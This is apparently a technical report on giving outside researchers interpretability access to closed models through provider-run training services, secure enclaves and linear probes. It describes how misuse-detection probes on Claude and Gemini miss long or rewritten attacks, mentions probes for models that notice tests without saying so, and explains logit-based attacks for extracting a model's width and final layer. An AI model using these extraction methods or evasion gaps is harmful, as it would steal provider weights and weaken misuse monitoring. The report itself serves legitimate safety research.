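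### Training through a few fixed operations

Tinker accepts much less from its users. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer and calls a handful of operations on the company's servers. These operations compute gradients, update the parameters, generate text, and save and load the results. The service covers open models from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. Users can download the trained weights.

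Users can also define their own loss function without sending it to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works. The server first runs the model and returns the log-probability s_i of each target token. The user's computer calculates the loss L from these numbers, along with the rate at which L changes with each of them. By the chain rule, the gradient for the trainable parameters θ is

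∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂s_i) × (∂s_i/∂θ), summed over the tokens i

The user's computer supplies the first factor. The server computes the sum by running a standard training step on a simple substitute loss, in which each log-probability is multiplied by that factor. This gives the exact gradient but takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long.

Under this division of labour, only one number per target token crosses the boundary in each direction. An SAE's loss depends on an internal activation, so the same arrangement would export 4,096 numbers per token. To avoid that export, a dictionary service would have to compute the loss on the provider's side. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference page for version 0.38.0, describes an option to run a custom loss on the server, but that loss still works on log-probabilities. The page lists no operation that returns activations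 or trains a network attached to one layer, so Tinker cannot currently train an SAE.

A provider could still copy the design by offering operations to capture activations from a layer, train a dictionary on them for a given number of steps, report the dictionary's quality and export it. The researcher could raise the sparsity penalty when too many latents are active, or stop a run that is going badly, without submitting code or seeing the activations.

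### Fine-tuning a dictionary end to end

Tinker's servers already send gradients through frozen models for outside users. End-to-end fine-tuning of a dictionary requires this too. With the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x in the running model, the loss is

L = D(p(x), p(x̂)) + c‖x − x̂‖²

D measures how much the replacement changes the next-token probabilities p, and c is the weight on the reconstruction error. The provider cannot calculate the gradients of D in advance and export them with the activations, because x̂ changes whenever the dictionary does.

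The researcher and the provider could split the computation only if the researcher sent in x̂ for each token and the provider returned a gradient of the same length. Every pass would then send out as much data as exporting the activations, and the gradients would also contain information about the upper layers.

End-to-end training takes more compute even when everything runs inside the provider's boundary. For a dictionary halfway up a 32-layer model, ordinary SAE training runs 16 layers per token. End-to-end training runs all 32 to get the original probabilities, then runs the upper 16 again with the reconstruction in place. It also sends gradients back through those 16, which takes roughly as much compute as running them forward again. In total, running the model takes about four times as much compute as in ordinary training. Limiting end-to-end training to a short final phase, as McDougall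 and colleagues did, keeps the extra compute manageable.

### Capturing activations from a model in service

Providers run their models on inference engines, programs that combine requests from many users to keep the hardware busy. Running a separate copy of a large model for a tool is costly, so it helps if the tool can work inside the engine. Cooney's *vLLM-lens* is a plug-in for vLLM, an open-source inference engine. It attaches hooks, small functions that run when a layer finishes and copy its output. Because vLLM mixes tokens from different requests in the same pass, the plug-in uses the engine's record of where each request begins and ends to copy only the output for the relevant request's tokens. It can also steer a model by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream.

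In Cooney's example of extracting activations, the user lists the layers and asks the model to generate one token, so nearly all the computation goes into processing the supplied text. A dictionary-training job would look much the same. The plug-in captures the residual stream, which is enough for SAEs, but transcoders need the MLP's inputs and outputs, which someone would have to edit the code to capture. The plug-in also sends the activations back to the user, so a closed provider would have to redirect them into a training buffer.

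### What enclaves add

All of these systems require the researcher to trust whoever operates the machines. An enclave reduces the need for that trust. Its processor encrypts everything in memory with keys that the operator cannot read, and signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An outside party can check this signed report, called an attestation, by verifying the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and comparing the fingerprint with that of the software both sides agreed on. The fingerprints will not match if even one file differs.

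Pour Demain used enclaves to examine the internals of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running with vLLM-lens on eight Nvidia H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on the blog of Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that hosted the test. They attribute the measurements to a technical brief by Pour Demain. Alejandro Tlaie, who worked on the project, had earlier examined how to secure such access to a model's internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

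The reported overhead was 33 to 38%. This range seems to combine results for GLM-5.1 and an unnamed model whose running times the post also lists.

| Setup | Without enclave | With enclave | Overhead | Overhead for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not listed |
| vLLM-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

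A CUDA Graph records the hundreds of instructions that a graphics processor (GPU) carries out to generate one token, so that the main processor can send one instruction instead of hundreds. Replaying a recording would skip the hooks in vLLM-lens, which are pieces of Python, so the plug-in turns CUDA Graphs off. The main processor then has to send each instruction separately, and an enclave slows this down by encrypting the traffic between the two processors. Timings without hooks show that the hooks account for only a few percentage points of the overhead.

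The percentages understate how much the method slows the work, because they compare slow runs with other slow runs. Turning off CUDA Graphs made the work about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. With both vLLM-lens and the enclave, it took almost five times as long as with ordinary vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely remedy. Its plug-in includes the copying of activations in the CUDA Graph recording, using memory set aside beforehand, and the paper describes the remaining overhead as small. Nobody seems to have published a test of the plug-in in an enclave.

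Dictionary training should slow down less, because a model reading existing text can process thousands of tokens per pass, so each instruction to the GPU covers far more work than when the model writes one token at a time. This is an inference, since Pour Demain trained no dictionary. Collecting the activations could be slower, because vLLM-lens moves them across the encrypted connection into the main processor's memory. Keeping the activation buffer on the GPUs would avoid this transfer. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and GLM-5.1 takes up 744 at one byte per parameter, so there would be room for the buffer.

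### A closed model in an enclave

GLM-5.1 has public weights, so the enclave in that test had no secret model to protect. Work on closed models began with a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the rehearsal, which used the small open model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The researcher wrote code against mock versions of both, and each side reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it on GPT-2 and the five rows. The procedure took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, but moving data and computing took only 71 seconds of that. The researcher could see the model's architecture,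 which a real provider would want to hide.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google loaded the model into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, supplied prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons keeps. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

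The test covered only prompts and answers. No activations left the model, and nobody trained anything on them. Still, it shows that a provider will put closed weights into an enclave alongside an outsider's private material and let the outsider take the results.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their design lets each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them was too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

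The provider worries about outsiders taking its weights, but the researcher wants evidence that the provider itself ran the agreed job. The provider may also own the building and the machines. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, considers enclaves a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. An enclave in a neutral data centre would give the researcher better evidence, but the provider would have to send its weights there.

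Enclaves also make long jobs harder to supervise. Anthropic notes in its paper on confidential inference that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces. Some failures in dictionary training, such as most latents ceasing to activate, can be seen only in the run's metrics, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the code reports.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML paper, describes how an enclave, a standard interface to the model's internals and a controlled channel for results might fit together. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is a design that still needs to be built and tested.

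### A fixed recipe or the researcher's own code

A provider could offer a recipe that it has written itself, with a choice of settings, or it could run code that researchers submit.

| | Provider's recipe | Researcher's code |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Only the tools and settings on offer | Anything the permitted operations can express |
| Security review | Once for each version, plus a check of each file | Every submission, plus a stricter check of each file |
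| Cost | The provider builds and maintains it; jobs can share forward passes | Staff time for each review; jobs usually run separately |
| Proof of the right model | One software fingerprint for all users to check | A new program to approve for each job |

A fixed recipe does reduce flexibility. Within a couple of years of Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers had changed the sparsity penalty, added skip connections to transcoders and linked dictionaries across layers. A recipe written in early 2024 would have offered none of these options. But most users of an established tool want to change its size, layer, sparsity and training text, and a recipe can offer all of these as settings.

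Security review is a stronger reason to prefer the recipe. The provider's engineers can examine one program thoroughly and then reuse it, and a researcher who supplies only text and settings has no direct way to write raw activations into the file. With submitted code, each job needs its own review. Half an hour was enough to review a few lines of code that ran GPT-2, but a training program for a cross-layer transcoder would take longer. Trask and colleagues found in both pilots that procedure and coordination were a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

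Sharing forward passes could save a lot of money. On Llama-3.1 8B, training ten 16k dictionaries at layer 15 in separate jobs would take roughly 78 billion operations per token, most of them to run the model. Training all ten on the same text from a single pass would take about 15 billion. The saving would be larger on a bigger model, but researchers who need unusual text would not benefit.

Neither arrangement proves by itself that the provider used the right model. The attestation covers the software, and in the double-blind design the provider loads the weights separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma list certainty about the weights among the benefits of enclaves, but that requires a prior record of which weights are the right ones. The provider could publish a fingerprint of the weights it serves to customers, and the code in the enclave could check the loaded weights against it. The researcher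 could then send the same prompts to the enclave and to the public service and compare the answers. This would soon expose a different model but might miss a lightly modified copy.

A sensible first service would therefore be a training recipe with many settings. Researchers could develop the settings on an open model, which would serve as the mock model in OpenMined's procedure, and submit them once they work. The service could later accept NNsight-style graphs for methods the recipe does not cover.

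### What the researcher needs afterwards

Users cannot run a finished dictionary on text alone, because its encoder needs activations that only the provider can compute. Without examples of text that activates each latent, they have only a numbered list of directions.

The provider can solve part of this problem by recording, during training, the 20 places in the training text where each latent was most active. The researcher already has the text, so each entry needs only a position and an activation strength, and the list for a 16k dictionary takes up about 4 megabytes. This is usually enough to guess what a latent responds to. The list doesn't help with new text, such as transcripts from a later test for deception, or with experiments that change the model's behaviour.

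These require a remote encoding service. The researcher sends text, and the provider runs the model up to the right layer, applies the encoder and returns the active latents for each token. If 32 latents are active and each one's index and strength together take six bytes, the reply is 192 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the activation itself. NDIF and vLLM-lens already have most of the software needed to do this on open models. The researcher could also steer the model by naming a latent and a strength, and the provider would add the corresponding direction to the residual stream.

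A researcher who has the dictionary can turn these short replies back into approximate activations by multiplying each latent's value by its decoder direction and summing the results. With Koriagin and colleagues' best 16k dictionary, this would recover about 65% of the variance. So a provider that exports the dictionary and runs an encoding service is in effect exporting compressed activations, at about a fortieth of their original size. If the dictionary stays inside the provider's boundary, the researcher gets the latents' indices and values but not their directions.

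Keeping the trained dictionary inside the provider's boundary would restrict the researcher less than it might seem. The provider could compare dictionaries and calculate the connections between latents on request, and any work on new text depends on the provider anyway. It would also avoid the question of what an exported dictionary leaks. The main drawback is that the provider could withdraw the service, retire the model or study the researcher's queries. An enclave could at least hide the queries from the provider. Encoding takes in private text and returns a small result, so it is much closer to what Google and AVERI did with Gemini than a training run would be.

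## Experiments on probes, which need far less data and export

A provider could train a linear probe for an outside researcher without storing any activations. Training a dictionary means revisiting tens of millions of activations many times, but a probe often needs only a few thousand labelled examples. For the simplest kinds of probe, the provider needs only sums over those examples' activations.

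### Computing a probe from running sums

Suppose a researcher sends n labelled texts. The provider runs the model over each one and takes one activation x_i, for example at the last token. The label y_i is +1 if the text has the property and −1 if it does not. A least-squares probe is the vector w that minimizes

Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ discourages large weights. Let X be the table with one activation per row. Multiplying out the squares gives

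wᵀ(XᵀX)w − 2wᵀ(Xᵀy) + n + λ‖w‖²

so the activations matter only through two sums:

XᵀX = Σ x_i x_iᵀ

Xᵀy = Σ y_i x_i

XᵀX is a d-by-d matrix that adds up the products of every pair of entries in each activation. Xᵀy is a vector of length d. The provider's program can add each activation to both sums and then delete it. When the texts run out, it solves for the probe:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Appending a constant 1 to every activation also gives the offset b. The λ term is needed when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because XᵀX then has no inverse.

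The difference-of-means probe, w = μ₊ − μ₋, is simpler still: the two class averages require only two vector sums and two counts.

A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix adds. Let (2, 1) and (0, −1) have the property, and let (0, 1) and (−2, −1) lack it. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This gives the four activations scores of 4, 0, 0 and −4, so the middle two are tied even though they belong to different classes. For least squares, XᵀX has rows (8, 4) and (4, 4), and Xᵀy is (4, 0). With λ at zero, the solution is w = (1, −1), and the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The classes are now perfectly separated because the matrix accounts for the two coordinates' tendency to rise and fall together.

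| Item, for a width of 4,096 | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Finished probe, at 16 bits | 4,096 | 8 KiB |
| Xᵀy, at 32 bits | 4,096 | 16 KiB |
| Two class averages, at 32 bits | 8,192 | 32 KiB |
| XᵀX, at 32 bits | 16.8 million | 64 MiB |
| 16k dictionary, at 16 bits | 134 million | 256 MiB |

None of these sizes depends on the number of texts. A 16k dictionary takes up as much space as 32,768 probes.

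Deleting the activations makes mistakes harder to fix. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes probes that predict when a robot-control model will fail. The training labels marked the last 20 steps before a failure, but the evaluation labels marked the last 15. Because the experiment's log held every activation, researchers could correct the labels and refit the probe without running the robot again. A provider that kept only the sums would have to run the model over the texts again.

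### Why the matrix should stay inside, and why dictionaries have no equivalent

The provider should export w but keep XᵀX private. If a researcher submits a single text, they can recover its activation from the matrix, up to sign. They can do the same for one text in a batch by submitting the batch with and without that text and subtracting one matrix from the other. Even for a large batch, the matrix contains over 8 million distinct numbers describing how the layer's entries vary together.

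Probes can leak activations too. If each class has only one text, the difference of means is the difference between two activations. Requiring a minimum number of distinct texts per class would make this harder. The probe's size also limits how much can leak, because it has no more numbers than one activation. Copying a million activations this way would take about a million jobs.

An SAE cannot learn from fixed sums because its encoder sets most latents to zero, and which ones it sets to zero depends on the individual activation and on parameters that change throughout training. Without that step, the autoencoder would be linear and XᵀX would be enough to train it. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the best purely linear autoencoder is principal component analysis, which finds at most d perpendicular directions. For example, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0,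 1) and (0, −1) have the same XᵀX as the same points rotated by 45 degrees, but the ideal sparse dictionaries for the two sets point in different directions.

Logistic regression, a very common way to train probes, has no exact summary either. This matters little because labelled datasets are small. At a width of 4,096, 70,000 activations take up about 570 megabytes, which the provider can hold in memory during training and then delete.

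### Whether probes can replace dictionaries

Probes would be a poor substitute for dictionaries if dictionaries were much better at detecting things. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They used last-token activations from layer 20 of the open model Gemma-2-9B, with at most 1,024 training examples per task. For the SAE probes, they passed each activation through a public dictionary, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression on those. The competing methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression and small neural networks.

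Kantamneni and colleagues then picked the method that scored best on validation data for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on unseen test data. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They had expected dictionaries to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

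They also did worse than logistic regression on many of the eight tasks with altered test inputs. One latent that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

An earlier Anthropic study, which took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their tasks. The share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

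At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a single task of more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) absent from training. A linear probe achieved an AUC of 0.999 on the test examples. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap.

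Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. On the new jailbreaks, performance dropped by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. A probe trained on activations rebuilt from an encoding service's replies would therefore lack some of the information it needs.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and found a similar result for detection. According to Peng and colleagues, four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than the SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model's answers towards a concept better than raising a latent did.

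These experiments all used open models, and none of the dictionaries was ideal. One objection in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task. A concept might correspond to a few latents in another layer, and choosing the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation. More training data seems unlikely to close the gap, because the accuracy of probes on the latents hardly changed when Koriagin and colleagues trained their dictionaries on more distinct activations.

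### Known and unknown concepts

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. Peng and colleagues argue that we can learn little from the negative results about what dictionaries do best. Detection and steering start from a concept that someone has already named. A reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so a probe with direct access to the activation has an advantage. Dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has named, which is also why Templeton and colleagues trained them.

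Peng and colleagues describe two successes of this kind. In one, researchers used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers click. In the other, Anthropic's researchers traced the concepts a model represents while it does addition or plans a line of poetry. Only the second is a good argument for training a dictionary on a closed model, because the first is about headlines, and an open model can supply the representations.

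The evidence for SAEs as discovery tools is also weaker because researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find that a dataset of human and AI-written text was flawed because the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it scored highest mostly on punctuation. A provider could do the same for an outside researcher and return only the positions of the highest scores.

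Smith and colleagues similarly found from latents that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They also point out that this check does not require a dictionary for the model under study, since the flaw is in the text. An outsider can therefore clean a dataset using a public dictionary for an open model, then send the dataset to the closed model's provider to train a probe.

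### Probes on Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google have both trained probes on their own closed models to detect misuse. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025) trained probes on Claude 3 Sonnet with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. They averaged the activations over each prompt, so each prompt contributed one vector.

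A probe that scored the average activation at test time did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. A second probe was trained the same way but scored each token separately, took a moving average of the scores, and used its highest value. It performed between two classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model, and it added almost no computation. The test attacks came from people trying to defeat other classifiers on other Claude models, so they do not show how well the probes would resist direct attacks.

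Anthropic later ran that harder test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Using more than about a quarter of their training data did not improve it. When they set the alarm threshold to flag 0.1% of a public set of ordinary chats, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded on a test set drawn from about 7,000 exchanges. Using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

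For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a probe to screen all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, which did not affect users, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for the larger classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to check everything with a single large classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system. According to *Section 3*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also uses probes to monitor three categories of cyber use.

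A probe that reads every layer is still small. With 46 layers and a width of 4,096, it has about 188,000 weights, or 368 KiB at 16 bits each. Its XᵀX matrix, however, would take up about 142 gigabytes, so the provider would train the probe by gradient descent instead.

Google's experiments show more clearly how probes fail when inputs change. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The tests included requests buried in code, in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

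| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
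| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The rolling version does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score of a short attack. The linear probe with a moving average also caught nearly all the long attacks, but it falsely flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

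Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe's main weakness but made training 22 times as expensive. One layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up as much space as a million ordinary training examples with one vector each. A research service offering probes on long agent transcripts would face the same cost.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The rolling attention probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the remaining 8%. This gave a lower overall error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide. Google has since put probes into production for Gemini, using lessons from this work.

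Probes can also go out of date when the provider updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that fail at their chosen alarm threshold after such an update. Retraining takes little work if the provider keeps the labelled texts. If the model doesn't change, some probes still work well on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up facts in its prompt. On all six open models, the probes were still better than the model's own confidence at detecting errors when the vocabulary, filler text or amount of interfering material changed.

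### What an outsider could learn from probes alone

The providers' own staff trained all the probes on Claude and Gemini, but an outside researcher could supply labelled text and choose a layer for such a project without access to the activations.

| Research question | Tool | What leaves the provider's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe tell from the activations that the model has noticed a test? | Probe | 8 KiB, or one score per text |
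| In which of 32 layers is this clearest? | One probe per layer | 256 KiB |
| Does the probe still work in another language or on longer prompts? | The same probe on new text | One score per text |
| What distinguishes the cases where the model misbehaves, if nobody has a guess? | SAE | A list of latents with example positions |
| How does an MLP layer turn one concept into another? | Transcoder | Connection strengths, or the dictionary |

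Some questions about known concepts can be answered without activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its conversations for misuse after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an addition to other defences, not a replacement. Probes are more valuable where the model's own account may be incomplete, for example when it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so.

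A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict a label, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, the provider could steer the model with the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and report how the answers change. The probe may also learn to recognise a benchmark's formatting if all the test scenarios come from one benchmark and all the ordinary conversations from another.

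A researcher without a dictionary for the closed model can still look for unexpected concepts in an open model, write labelled examples of them, and ask the provider to train probes for them on the closed model. This would directly test whether a finding carries over, without exporting a dictionary. It would miss any concept that only the closed model represents, and finding those would require the provider to train a dictionary on the closed model.

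## Theory of what a dictionary can reveal about the weights

An exported dictionary could reveal far more about a closed model to an outsider than a probe could. Its dimensions reveal the model's shape, and its size limits how much information it can carry. An SAE's directions show where the model's activations lie, while a transcoder approximates what one of the model's layers computes. Nobody seems to have tested any of this on a dictionary exported from a closed model, so these claims rest on mathematics, toy models and open models.

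### Shape

A dictionary's decoder bias has one number for each dimension of the activations, so anyone who opens the file can read off the model's width, d. A suite with one dictionary per layer also reveals the number of layers. The width and number of layers together give a rough estimate of the model's size. A standard transformer has about 12d² weights per layer, so 32 layers with a width of 4,096 suggest 6.4 billion weights, plus the tables of token vectors. Llama-3.1 8B has those dimensions and 8 billion weights in total. The estimate fails for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in each layer and use only a few of them per token.

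Some providers keep the width secret, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary customers could work it out. Their attack uses the model's last step, which multiplies the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, by a matrix W_U with one row per token in the vocabulary:

z = W_U h

The result z holds one score, called a logit, for each token. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the possible logit vectors fill only a d-dimensional slice of a much larger space. If d were 2, the logits for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the logits for the first two. An attacker can therefore find the width, d, by collecting logit vectors for more than d prompts and counting how many are independent of each other. Rounding errors keep this count from being exact, so Carlini and colleagues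 looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each further independent direction contributes. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, they found the drop at 2,047, one short of the true width of 2,048.

Production APIs did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias B to token i lifts it into the top five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. The two log-probabilities y then give the difference between the original logits:

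z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

This recovers the whole vector, four tokens at a time. Carlini and colleagues found the widths of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $1 and $2, and recovered their final layers for $4 and $12. Finding the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200, and they estimated that recovering its final layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked them not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. An exported dictionary would reveal a model's width for free.

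The attack recovers W_U only up to an unknown d-by-d matrix G, because W_U G applied to G⁻¹h gives the same logits as W_U applied to h. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) that major models no longer accept the queries the attack used. They also studied adding noise to the logits as a defence. An attacker can average out independent noise by repeating the prompt, and adding the same noise to every answer does not hide the width. Their defence computes the noise from the hidden state and a secret key, so a repeated prompt always gets the same noise.

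Later work by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, suggests that going further through the API is expensive. Models normalise the hidden state before the last step, which places it on a sphere, and W_U stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid would determine W_U up to a rotation of the hidden state, but it takes about d²/2 outputs. They priced these at over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the larger model's ellipsoid would then take thousands of years on 64 processors.

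Copying a model's behaviour may be easier than copying its weights, and it doesn't require a dictionary. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that logits also have approximately this low-dimensional structure over whole continuations. With the open model OLMo-1b, they could generate a response to one prompt by querying the model only on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, they prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure from its logits.

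A provider that wants to hide the width of an exported dictionary could adapt another defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed. They added small extra dimensions to the final layer of GPT-2 Small, which made its width look like 1,024 instead of 768. A provider could pad every vector in the dictionary with small random numbers and then mix the coordinates, though nobody has tested this on dictionaries.

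### Capacity

A dictionary file cannot reveal more bits of information about the weights than it holds. A single 16k dictionary is far smaller than the weights, so it cannot contain a copy of the model. A full suite of dictionaries can be several times larger than the weights, so this limit does not rule out a copy there.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a sparse dictionary typically has more parameters than the model layer it is trained on. Each MLP in Llama-3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, while a transcoder with 128k features for it would have about 1.07 billion parameters.

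A file large enough to hold the weights does not necessarily contain them. If the training procedure is fixed, the dictionary depends only on the model, the text and the random seed. Training code written by a researcher could put other information in the file, which is a reason to prefer fixed procedures that the provider can rerun to check the result.

### Residual-stream SAEs

An SAE trained on activations from halfway up a 32-layer model normally contains no information about the weights of the upper 16 layers, because those layers do not affect the activations below them. The exceptions are when the SAE is fine-tuned end to end, which sends gradients through the upper layers, and when the model wrote the training text itself, since the upper layers then affect that text. The model did write the text for the chat versions of the dictionaries by McDougall and colleagues.

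The lower layers do shape the activations, but different weights can produce the same ones. Take two small layers that each have two neurons and one input x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

y = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

Both layers return the absolute value of x for every input between −1 and 1. If the training text produces only such inputs, an SAE trained on y cannot distinguish the two layers. They differ outside that range. For example, at x = −3, the first returns 3 and the second returns 1. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the general point that dictionary methods decompose the activations a network's mechanisms produce, not the mechanisms themselves.

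An SAE's directions still partly align with the model's weights. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of its output weight vector to the residual stream, so a concept that depends on a single neuron will lie along that vector. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured a similar alignment with the embedding and unembedding matrices. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to see which output tokens it made more likely, then counted the latents whose top tokens were related, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer". On average across layers, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met this criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to over half in the last one. Many early-layer latents instead had encoder rows that aligned with the embeddings of particular input tokens.

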